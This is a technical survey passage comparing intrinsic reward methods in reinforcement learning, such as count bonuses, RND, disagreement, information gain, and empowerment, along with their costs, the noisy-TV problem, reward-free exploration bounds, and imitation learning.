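Most curiosity and novelty rewards need less computation than empowerment. They measure how unfamiliar an agent's experience is or how much the agent is learning. The simplest needs one look-up per step. The most general would suit any world that a computer could simulate, but no computer can calculate them.

### Counting visits

A count-based reward shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. A common form is

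r = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, including the present one. A cell earns the grid robot 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The robot stores one number per cell, and each step takes only a few operations.

Counts stop being useful when states almost never repeat. The 12-joint body has about 7 × 10¹⁵ poses, so a billion steps could cover at most one pose in seven million. Sasikumar (2017) explains in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* that nearly every state in such a case still has a count of zero when training ends. All unvisited states offer the same bonus, so the bonus can't guide the agent toward any particular one, and a pose one notch away from a familiar one counts as completely new.

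Pseudo-counts are a partial remedy, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes. The agent trains a density model that estimates how probable each state is, given the states seen so far. If the model gives a state the probability ψ before training on it and ψ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ψ(1 − ψ′) / (ψ′ − ψ)

If a state made up 2 of the first 100 observations, a simple tally gives ψ = 2/100 and ψ′ = 3/101, and the formula returns 2. A model that generalizes can also give a pseudo-count above zero to an unvisited state that resembles familiar ones. But the agent has to train the model at every step and run it before and after each update.

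### Prediction error and random networks

Another approach is to reward surprise. The agent trains a forward model f to predict the next state, and its reward is the squared error:

r = ‖s′ − f(s,a)‖²

As the model improves, familiar events earn less.

If the observations are images, most of this error may come from irrelevant details. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), one of the methods in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), therefore predicts a short list of features instead of the whole image. It learns these features by training an inverse model to identify the agent's action, so they tend to leave out details that don't help with this, such as leaves moving in the wind.

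Random network distillation (RND) doesn't predict the future at all. A network f with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them. The reward is

r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

If the fixed network outputs (0.3, −1.2) and the trained network outputs (0.1, −0.9), the reward is the squared error, 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The error tends to be small for observations like those in the training data, so it is a rough measure of how few similar observations the agent has seen.

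Unlike a table of counts, the trained network can forget. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) measured RND's reward for video game scenes in which the agent was about to die. The reward was lower after 60 million frames of training than after 20 million, but it had risen again by 100 million, even though the agent had already died many times in these situations. By then the agent was spending more time in an ocean area with different scenery, which may have caused the forgetting.

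### The noisy television

Prediction error has a weakness called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a robot can look either at a white wall or at a television whose screen is black (0) or white (1) at random. Its model starts by predicting 0 for the wall and 1 for the television, and each look halves the gap between the prediction and the best possible one. The best prediction is 1 for the wall, which leaves no error, and 0.5 for the television, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 whichever colour appears.

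Learning progress instead rewards the improvement in the model:

r = error before training − error after training

The average rewards are:

| Look | Prediction error, wall | Prediction error, television | Learning progress, wall | Learning progress, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 3rd | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10th | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

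With prediction error as the reward, the television gives more reward than the wall from the second look onwards. A thousand looks give a total of about 250 for the television and 1.33 for the wall, so the best policy is to watch the television forever. With learning progress, the rewards add up to the total fall in error, which is 1 for the wall and 0.25 for the television, however long the robot looks. After a few looks at each, the robot gets more reward by going somewhere new.

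RND's reward for watching this television would also fade, because there are only two pictures to learn. If every frame were a new pattern of random pixels, the reward would fade much more slowly, because the trained network would keep receiving images it had not been trained on.

### Telling noise from ignorance

Disagreement is another way to separate noise from things the agent can still learn. The agent trains several forward models from different starting points, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

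r = Var[ f₁(s,a), …, f_K(s,a) ]

If five models predict that a ball will stop at positions 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, the variance is 1.2. Once they have all learned that it stops at 3, the variance is zero. On the television, they all converge to 0.5, so the disagreement disappears even though the prediction error remains. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) points out that calculating prediction error requires the true next state, but calculating disagreement doesn't. An agent can therefore calculate the disagreement about an action before taking it, but it has to train K models instead of one.

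Measuring learning progress requires some record of how good the model used to be. The obvious method is to keep an old copy and compare its error with the current model's, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) shows that this comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something. The paper's method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains a second network to predict the previous model's error. The reward is the difference between the logarithms of that prediction and the current error. The paper proves, under assumptions that include normally distributed noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain. Because this is only a lower bound, the proof doesn't show that more information always brings more reward.

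Hou and colleagues tested several rewards on a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In a noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers.

| Reward | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
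| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error in ICM-style features | 91% | 13% |

The ICM-style features should have filtered out irrelevant noise. They probably failed because the agent switched the noise on itself, so its action could be inferred from the random numbers. Learning progress lost the least from the noise, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is unconvincing, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points. Without noise, it explored less than disagreement did.

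### Why does information gain need a list of possible worlds?

Information gain measures learning by how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works:

IG = Σ p(w|new) log₂ [ p(w|new) / p(w) ]

Here w is a possible world, p(w) is its probability before the observation, and p(w|new) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose the grid robot knows the outline of its room but not where the partitions are. Each of the 40 borders between neighbouring cells may or may not have a partition, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible rooms. If all are equally likely, the robot's first attempt to cross a border rules out half of them, so the robot earns a reward of 1 bit, but it earns nothing for trying the same border again.

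The robot needs these probabilities because the reward is the change in them. A single trained network gives only a best guess, not the other possibilities or how likely they are. In this example the robot needs only 40 separate probabilities, one for each border, because the partitions are independent. But if the builder put up only long straight walls, finding one piece of partition would change the odds of its neighbours, and the robot would have to consider combinations of partitions.

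A neural network that models the world may have many thousands of weights, each able to take any value, so an exact calculation would have to cover infinitely many possible models. Approximate methods keep a simplified distribution over the weights or use statistical models called Gaussian processes. Hou and colleagues say these methods need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

Information gain also stops on the noisy television. Suppose an agent thinks the screen is equally likely to be randomly black or white in each frame or permanently white. The first frame provides 0.31 bits on average, and the first black frame proves that the screen is random. On average, the agent's total gain can't exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with.

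This depends on what the information is about. Some agents measure information gain about the current state of the world instead of its rules. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. Each throw creates new uncertainty, and seeing the result removes it, which earns the agent log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. An agent with this reward could roll the die forever, even after it had learned how dice behave.

### The controllable toy

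Empowerment has the opposite weakness to prediction error, because it can over-reward control rather than noise. The noisy television adds nothing to the robot's empowerment, since the robot can't affect it. But a 64-setting version of the switch that Belikov warned about provides 6 bits at every step, compared with 3.70 bits from two moves in the middle of the robot's room. Learning progress from the switch runs out once the model can predict it, while the empowerment stays at 6 bits. In another of Belikov's examples, a robot with a notebook can earn a high reward by filling it with random symbols.

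Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve this problem, since people also get hooked on computer games and stop mainly because they run out of time or energy. He proposes experiments in which simulated agents have a limited supply of energy. As it ran low, their movements would become weaker and less predictable, which would lower their empowerment and give them a reason to leave the toy and find food. This approach would make the environment's designers responsible for preventing the fixation.

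### Curiosity about every computable world

All the practical methods depend on a particular model, and an agent can't be curious about patterns its model cannot represent. Two theoretical ideals remove this limit.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed the first formal methods for artificial curiosity, proposed rewarding an agent for compressing its experience better. The reward is

r = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

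where h is everything the agent has observed, and L_old and L_new are its compressed lengths in bits before and after learning. Suppose the agent has recorded a thousand alternating zeros and ones. If it first stores them as 1,000 bits and then discovers the rule "repeat 01", which takes 30 bits to write down, it earns 970. A thousand random bits from the television can't usually be shortened, so they earn nothing.

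An ordinary compression program can calculate this reward, although the computation required grows with the agent's memory. If the agent recompressed its whole history after each of a million steps, it would process about 5 × 10¹¹ observations. Ideal compression would use the shortest program that reproduces the history, but no algorithm can find that program in every case, because some short candidates run for a very long time before printing anything, others never finish, and no general method can tell them apart.

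The second ideal applies information gain to all computable worlds at once. Laurent Orseau introduced universal knowledge-seeking agents in 2011, and developed a version for worlds with randomness with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in 2013. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set out the mathematics. The agent's prediction is a weighted average over every world ν that a computer program could describe:

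ξ(e|a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e|a)

Here e is a sequence of observations, a is a sequence of actions, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the world ν. A world with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Before the agent has observed anything, the expected information gain of a plan is

V = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) Σ ν(e|a) log₂ [ ν(e|a) / ξ(e|a) ]

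The outer sum runs over worlds and the inner one over observations. V is high for plans whose results differ from world to world.

This reward suits any computable world because the sum includes every such world with a weight above zero. Evidence can raise the true world's weight however small it starts, so nobody has to choose a model that contains the true world. Leike and Hutter report that these agents eventually learn to predict even the results of actions they don't take. Orseau's earlier version, which rewards the entropy of the observations, works in deterministic worlds, but in other worlds noise distracts the agent. The random television, for example, would give the agent a reward of 1 bit per frame forever.

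The obstacle is the average, which Leike and Hutter prove no program can compute. The proof is short in the simplest case, where the agent only watches a string of bits. Suppose a program could compute the averaged probabilities. A second program could then use it to print, at every step, whichever bit has the lower averaged probability. The first t bits of its output would have an averaged probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But this second program is also one of the worlds being averaged. If its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the averaged probability of its output can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After 101 bits this contradicts the upper bound of 2⁻¹⁰¹, so the first program can't exist.

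A computer can still approximate the ideal by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Leike and Hutter prove that this process can approach nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policies, but nobody can tell at any point whether the current answer is good.

### How much do these rewards slow training?

The rough counts below assume networks with 100,000 weights. Running such a network takes about two operations per weight, or about six if it is also trained.

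| Reward | What the agent stores or trains | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | One number per visited state | Fewer than 10 |
| Prediction error | One trained network | 600,000 |
| RND | One fixed and one trained network | 800,000 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Two trained networks | 1.2 million |
| Disagreement, five models | Five trained networks | 3 million |
| Exact information gain, unknown partitions | 1.1 trillion probabilities | Several trillion |
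| Universal knowledge-seeking | Every computable world | Not computable |

The network-based reward that takes the fewest operations still takes over 5,000 times as many as the simulated infant's dense reward. But all the network-based rewards in the table take far fewer than the about 15 million operations that the ant's empowerment estimate needed.

Total training time differs much less than these ratios, because training also includes simulating the world and updating the policy. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) timed several methods on simulated control tasks. ICM and RND took about the same time, up to 14 minutes per run on a task with a running robot. Disagreement was 20 to 30% slower, and VIME, which approximates information gain, took about three times as long as ICM and RND.

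Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of reward. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), training with a novelty bonus was 1.5 to 2 times slower than with other methods, partly because one network ran on the main processor instead of the graphics card. Memory can also be the limiting factor. The experiments in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) took roughly the same time with every bonus, but the researchers reserved 160 gigabytes of memory for their own method on one Atari game and 16 for everything else.

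The fairest comparison for curiosity and novelty rewards may be with methods that explore without a separate reward. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) presents one that needs no extra networks and trained faster in the survival game Craftax than the standard algorithm with RND added.

### What have agents learned from curiosity?

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. The agents did surprisingly well in many of the games, even though they received no reward for scoring points. Games suit curiosity unusually well, since new scenery often appears only when the player makes progress, and dying sends the player back to a familiar place.

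Taiga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, added exploration bonuses to the game score and compared them across the whole Atari suite. The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, but overall they had no meaningful advantage over taking a random action now and then. They often made results worse in games that are easy to explore.

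Some of the disappointing results may have come from poor implementations. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rebuilt eight intrinsic rewards in a common framework. In a large grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door, earlier work had reported a success rate of 0% for both ICM and RND, and the new versions reached 60%. Another reward's success rate fell from 25% to 12%. Their agents also completed several levels of Super Mario Bros. without a task reward. An intrinsic reward may therefore need careful work on details such as how to scale it, even if its formula doesn't have to be rewritten for each new task.

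More recent methods cope better with noise. Hou and colleagues tested Learning Progress Monitoring in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, the agent visited 1,434 places, more than with any other method tested, though another method did slightly better without noise. They also combined the reward with the score in six Atari games and got the best results in four. In a version of Space Invaders where doing nothing replaced the screen with a random photograph, the agent's score fell by 3.9%, while the method that had been best without noise scored nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

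RND is still a common baseline, but not always a strong one. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it on four small control problems, including a car in a valley and a river the agent must swim up. A method that adds bonuses to the agent's value estimates instead of its rewards did better than RND across the four. An older method that trains several value networks on different samples of the agent's experience also did better than RND.

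## Does a reward that ignores the task help with the tasks people want done?

An agent that explores a maze out of curiosity learns where the corridors lead, which should help if someone later asks it to reach a particular room. It would learn much less of use by spending the same time mastering a switch with 64 settings. Theorists have worked out how much experience an agent needs to prepare for any later task, and experiments show how much intrinsic rewards help with particular tasks.

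### The price of preparing for any reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The agent first explores an unknown environment for a number of episodes without receiving any reward. Someone then chooses a reward function, which gives between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent must use only its records of those episodes to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible.

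Suppose the world has S states and A actions, and each attempt lasts H steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of attempts the agent needs in the worst case is

S × A × H² / ε², if it knows the reward from the start

S² × A × H² / ε², if the reward could be anything

Jin and colleagues proved that no method can beat the second figure in general. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) cites a later algorithm that matches it, and proves that the figure rises by another factor of H if the world's rules can change between steps of an attempt.

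For attempts of ten steps, five actions and an ε of 0.1, the formulas give:

| States | Attempts, known reward | Attempts, any later reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 million | 31 million |
| 500 | 25 million | 12.5 billion |

These figures describe the hardest worlds, where chance plays a large part. The grid robot would need far fewer attempts, since in a predictable room it only has to try each action once in each cell. The ratio between the columns equals the number of states and is more informative than the figures themselves.

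The ratio comes from what the agent has to estimate. If it knows the reward, it needs only the average value of what follows each action in each state. Estimating an average to within 0.1 takes roughly 100 tries. If the reward could be anything, the agent needs the probability of every possible next state, because somebody might later reward any combination of them. With 25 possible next states, that takes roughly 2,500 tries. To prove their lower bound, Jin and colleagues built a world in which many states each lead to many others with nearly equal probabilities, so that small differences decide which action is best.

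Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the extra factor disappears if the later rewards come from a moderately long list fixed in advance, even if the agent never sees the list while exploring. Each reward on the list requires only its own averages, and the same records can supply all of them. But their formula has a second term that is negligible only when ε is tiny, below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 25 states, five actions and ten steps. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises this limit to a more usable 0.004.

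In the worst case, preparing for every possible reward is about as hard as learning S tasks separately, while preparing for a fixed list of rewards is only slightly harder than learning one task. The extra difficulty also depends on the structure of the world. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) covers linear worlds, where the extra difficulty disappears.

These guarantees require a suitable way of exploring. Jin and colleagues' agent gives itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in one particular state at one particular step, learns a policy for getting there, and repeats this for every state and step. It then collects its records by following a random mixture of these policies. Ridel and Cohen start from a single policy that maximizes

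Σ log μ(s,a)

where μ(s,a) is the probability of visiting state s and taking action a there. Because of the logarithm, raising a rare visit from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising a common one from 10% to 20%. This is close in spirit to a count-based reward. Maximizing the entropy of the visited states sounds similar, but the best guarantee Jin and colleagues could derive for an existing algorithm of that kind grows with S⁵.

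### Does empowerment prepare an agent for later tasks?

An agent that maximizes empowerment goes to states with many options and waits there, rather than spreading its visits over the whole world. Salge and colleagues conjectured that this would still help with a wide range of goals, and Ji and colleagues examined the conjecture mathematically in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

In their setting, an agent in state s₀ has a set of skills. Somebody draws a random reward for every state, independently, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance equal to the number of states. The agent then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Its adaptation, J, is the average reward it gets this way:

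J(s₀) = E[ max over skills z of E[ r(s⁺) | s₀, z ] ]

where s⁺ is a later state. If the world has finitely many states,

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z;S⁺|s₀) / (0.8 × √(2π)), or about I/2

with the mutual information I measured in nats. For the best possible set of skills, I is the state's empowerment.

An agent with only two skills illustrates why such a bound holds. If both skills lead to the same states, they earn the same under every reward, so choosing between them gains nothing and J is 0. If they lead to different states, the difference between their rewards is random, and choosing the better skill gains on average the standard deviation of that difference divided by √(2π). In the 25-cell room, each cell's reward has a standard deviation of 5, so for two skills that end in different cells, the difference has a standard deviation of 7.07 and J is 2.82. High mutual information requires skills with clearly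 different results, so it guarantees some gain from choosing between them.

The guarantee can be far below the true value. If the robot has a skill for ending in each of the 25 cells, and only the final cell counts, the mutual information is 4.64 bits, or 3.22 nats. The theorem guarantees a J of at least 1.6, but the actual value is about 9.8. The theorem also assumes that the agent can tell which skill is best for the new reward, so it doesn't count the steps spent finding that skill.

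Nor does the theorem guarantee that a more empowered state is better for later tasks. Suppose that from state X the robot can go to either of two rooms without fail. From state Y it can aim for any of three rooms, but it reaches the right one only 85% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. If the reward in each room has a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| Starting state | Empowerment | Average reward after choosing the best skill |
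|---|---|---|
| X, two rooms, reliable | 1.00 bit | 0.56 |
| Y, three rooms, less reliable | 0.83 bits | 0.66 |

An agent that maximizes empowerment goes to X, although Y would serve it better. Mistakes at Y greatly reduce mutual information but lower the average reward only in proportion to the mistakes.

In continuous worlds the mismatch has no limit. A robot that can stop its hand at any of 1,024 distinguishable positions within one millimetre has 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward for a task changes by at most 1 per metre, the rewards at these positions differ by at most 0.001. A robot that can only go to the four corners of a room five metres square has 2 bits, but the rewards at those corners can differ by as much as 7. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for smoothly varying rewards shrinks towards zero. The theorem for finite worlds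 avoids this problem because it assumes each state's reward is drawn independently, so moving one cell can change the reward as much as crossing the room.

The guarantee also fails in finite worlds if some rewards are more likely than others. The switch with 64 settings provides 6 bits of empowerment, but if all the intended tasks concern the door, every setting earns the same reward. Ji and colleagues prove that under such conditions a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no adaptation. Counting only variables that matter to people, such as the ball's position in the ant's arena, reduces this risk but requires some idea of the later tasks.

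### Pretraining before the task

The most direct test is to train an agent on an intrinsic reward, then give it a task and compare it with an agent that learns the task from scratch. Schneider, Krug and colleagues did this in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), using a grid world with five actions, much like the robot's room but larger. They computed the exact empowerment of every cell, trained a policy to maximize it, and then trained the same policy to reach a goal.

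Instead of one horizon, they used a weighted sum over many:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

where Eₙ is the n-step empowerment and λ is 0.95. With a single horizon, the results depended on its length. A short horizon gave less benefit, and with 32 steps nearly all cells had the same empowerment. The weighted sum worked well without such tuning, and the exact value of λ made little difference.

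The benefit depended on the algorithm that learned the task:

| Algorithm | Effect of pretraining on empowerment |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, which learns from the total reward of whole attempts | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic, which also learns value estimates | Faster, but by a smaller margin |
| PPO, a widely used refinement of actor-critic | No clear improvement |
| DQN, which learns the value of each action | Faster learning and better final results |

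Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly makes learning less erratic, so it helps least with algorithms that already keep learning stable. That may be right, but the algorithms weren't compared under the same conditions. PPO and DQN received images that showed the goal, while the other two received only the agent's position and learned each goal separately.

They also compared two ways of using empowerment. One policy sought cells with high empowerment, and the other spread its visits over the cells it could reach. Both learned new goals faster than an untrained policy, but the one that sought high empowerment did better. A plausible reason is that cells with high empowerment are close to most goals. In the five-by-five room, a random cell is on average 2.4 moves from the centre and 4 from a corner.

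These gains cover only the second stage of training. The first stage required the exact rules of the grid and an empowerment value for every cell. Schneider and colleagues leave the computational difficulty of larger worlds to future work.

In larger simulated worlds, the evidence is positive but uneven. The empowerment bonus that Garg and colleagues learned from recordings helped on its own in five of nine tests. On the cube, ant-maze and teleporter tasks, it also improved agents that already had a novelty bonus (RND), which suggests that empowerment and novelty guide agents in partly different ways.

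Physical robots can also learn reusable skills without a task reward. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot with a reward for skills whose effects were predictable and different from one another. The robot learned to walk in several directions with different gaits, and a planner then combined these skills to reach goals without further training. The method suits navigation well because the reward encourages movement in different directions. Assembling a device or plugging in a charger requires a precise result, which such a reward does not specifically encourage.

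### Crafter with and without its own reward

Crafter, the survival game in which Skills Estimate Empowerment unlocked seven to eight of 22 achievements, also has its own reward. It gives players 1 point the first time they unlock each achievement in an attempt, plus small adjustments for changes in health. *Craftax* (Matthews et al., 2024) trained PPO on this reward in a fast version of the game. After a billion steps, the agent averaged 90% of the maximum reward, equivalent to about 20 achievements. The run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

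| Agent | Reward | Achievements per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The game's achievement reward | About 20 |
| Skills Estimate Empowerment | Empowerment over the inventory | 7 to 8 |
| Best earlier intrinsic method | Exploration only | About 5.5 |

The empowered agent did much worse than PPO, even though it used at least as many steps. That isn't surprising, because PPO trained on almost exactly the quantity in the last column. That reward was also easy to write, since the game's designers had already listed the 22 achievements. Anyone who wants those achievements has little reason to use an intrinsic reward.

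However, a broad intrinsic reward can produce more useful behaviour than a task reward that covers only part of what people want. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a simple hand-designed reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. This agent learned to survive, but not to do the more complex crafting that the empowered agent learned.

### Adding a bonus to the task reward

Instead of training in two stages, an agent can pursue both rewards at once, as in the mixed reward for the grid robot. A simple version leaves the task reward at full weight:

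r = r_task + β × r_int

where the weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. If β is too small, the bonus has no effect, and if it is too large, the agent neglects the task. No fixed value suits every task, because the two rewards have different units. A designer may have to balance bits of empowerment against metres walked.

The weight can also change which policy is best. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) gives an example with six states in a row, where the agent can move left or right. Arriving in any of the first three states earns an intrinsic reward of 1. Arriving in the last state earns a task reward of 10 and an intrinsic reward of 1, and ends the attempt.

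Suppose the agent starts in the first state and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the end scores 6.56 + 2.56β, while stepping back and forth among the first states forever scores 10β.

| Weight β | Going to the end | Staying near the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.84 | 5 |
| 1 | 9.12 | 10 |

The best policy changes when β reaches 0.88. With a discount factor of 0.99, it changes at 0.10, because rewards the agent can collect forever count for more. A weight that is safe under one discount factor can be far too high under another.

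A bonus that depends only on the state can change the best policy, because the policy determines which states the agent visits and so how much bonus it collects. Malomgré and Simoens also offer a proof that such a bonus cannot change the best policy, but their own example shows that the proof is mistaken. Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy unchanged by penalizing the agent for leaving a state with high potential, but an ordinary bonus has no such penalty.

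Curiosity rewards often fade as the agent learns, but empowerment rewards don't, so a fixed bonus can keep an agent in a highly empowered state indefinitely. Garg and colleagues avoided this by basing their bonus on the highest empowerment in each attempt. They also steadily reduced the bonus's weight to zero over the first half of training, which worked better than keeping it constant. Once the weight is zero, the best policy is again the best one for the task, although the agent may still have to unlearn some habits.

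How fast the weight is reduced also needs tuning. Malomgré and Simoens multiplied the weight by a constant just below 1 at every step. After a million steps, a constant of 0.999999 leaves 37% of the original weight, and 0.999995 leaves less than 1%. Their own bonus rewards similarity to states in expert demonstrations. A simulated walker trained with it scored about 5,050 with a constant of 0.999999 and 4,190 with 0.999997, though the second score varied a great deal between runs. They recommend reducing the weight faster when the expert is poor.

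### When curiosity gets in the way

A bonus can slow learning even if it doesn't change the best policy, because the agent spends time on unfamiliar states instead of the task. Malomgré and Simoens added ICM and RND bonuses to the dense rewards of standard simulated bodies that swim, hop, walk or run. Even at about 1% of the task reward, a bonus could hinder learning. With ICM, the running "half-cheetah" learned very erratically. A dense reward for moving forward already guides learning at each step, so the agent has little need to look for novelty.

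More surprisingly, the bonuses didn't help when the reward was sparse. In a second test, agents earned a reward only at checkpoints along the way, and could not observe how far they had travelled. The average scores were:

| Body | Task reward only | With RND | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 23.5 | 14.2 | −0.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 89.3 | 52.8 | 56.6 |
| Ant | 4.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The scores come from five runs each and vary widely, so the exact differences mean little, but there is no sign of a benefit. One likely reason is that an attempt that ended early scored −1, and unusual movements can easily end an attempt for the walker and the ant. The half-cheetah's attempts couldn't end early, and with ICM it lost about 37% of its score, while the other two lost all of theirs. But with RND, it lost about as large a share as the walker. Malomgré and Simoens used these bonuses only as a baseline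 for their own method, and someone who tuned them as carefully as that method might get better results.

In the Atari comparisons, bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge but not across the whole suite. Together with the evidence above, this shows that sparse reward alone is a poor guide to whether curiosity will help. Curiosity helps when new situations tend to lie on the way to success, as new rooms do in a maze, but much less when most new situations are failures, such as different ways of falling over.

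### Which conditions favour which reward?

For a single task with a reliable measure of progress, the evidence favours a dense hand-designed reward without a curiosity bonus. A sparse reward may be enough if success is easy to check and the agent succeeds often enough by chance. Crafter's achievement reward is between dense and sparse, because early achievements such as collecting wood are easy to reach by accident and make later ones possible.

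Adding an intrinsic reward is more promising when the agent would almost never succeed by chance and nobody has a good measure of progress, as with the robot looking for the door in the ten-by-ten room. The designer should then reduce the intrinsic reward's weight during training and compare the result with that of training on the task reward alone.

Training on an intrinsic reward alone makes most sense when people expect to set many tasks in the same world but don't yet know which ones. The theoretical support is strongest when the world has few states or the tasks come from a limited list. In a continuous world, the agent's options also have to differ in ways that matter for those tasks, so whoever chooses the variables still needs a rough idea of what people will want the agent to do.

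## What does imitation learning cost in place of reward design?

Demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a reward function for it. Imitation learning removes the need to write one, but someone has to record the demonstrations, adapt them to the agent's body and pay for the training.

### Copying actions and tracking motions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions directly. Training minimises the sum of −ln π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a. A pair adds 0.11 to the sum if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. This works only if the recordings include the actions. A video of a dancer, for example, doesn't show motor commands that a robot could copy.

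Motion tracking needs only the poses. The agent finds the motor commands by reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the recording. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, trained a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints this way. The most heavily weighted tracking term in their reward compares the robot's head, wrists and ankles with the same five points in the recording:

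r = 2 × exp(−d² / 0.1²)

Here d² is the average squared distance, with distances in metres. The robot earns 2 points per step for a perfect match, 1.56 if all five points are 5 centimetres off, 0.74 if they are 10 centimetres off, and 0.04 if they are 20 centimetres off.

This formula doesn't refer to specific motions such as walking or dancing, so a designer can teach a new motion by supplying a new recording. Luo and colleagues used one reward, with the same weights, for 317,189 clips that ranged from sword fighting to walking with an injured leg. The trained policy also followed 98.5% of 7,016 clips of kinds of motion absent from its training. The reward takes roughly a thousand operations per step, far fewer than any intrinsic reward that runs a neural network.

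The general policy, SONIC, also did better than a specialist. It stayed upright in 98.5% of test runs at speeds of up to 5 metres per second, compared with 43% for OpenHomie, a controller trained with a reward for walking at a commanded speed. Most of the difference came from speeds above 2 metres per second. SONIC used much more computation, but OpenHomie stopped improving when Luo and colleagues trained it on more than eight graphics processors (GPUs).

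### When do copying errors compound?

Suppose a copied policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert visited. After one mistake the agent may be somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow, and it may go on making mistakes until the attempt ends. For an attempt of T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

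because a first mistake at the start can spoil all T steps, one at the second step can spoil T − 1, and so on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of this kind, which grows with the square of the horizon. With ε at 0.001, the results are:

| Steps in the attempt | Mistakes if the agent recovers at once | Spoiled steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
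| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

One remedy is to collect examples where the agent goes wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, in which the learned policy takes control and the expert labels each state it visits with the right action. The agent then trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. If the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake, the agent's total error grows only in proportion to the horizon. However, the expert has to remain available throughout training, so the demonstrations take more of the expert's time.

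More recent theory suggests that this extra work is often unnecessary. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, considered an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. The learner chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's, using the logarithmic measure above. With probability 1 − δ, the learned policy scores at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

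below the expert, where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies in the set and R is the largest total reward an attempt can give.

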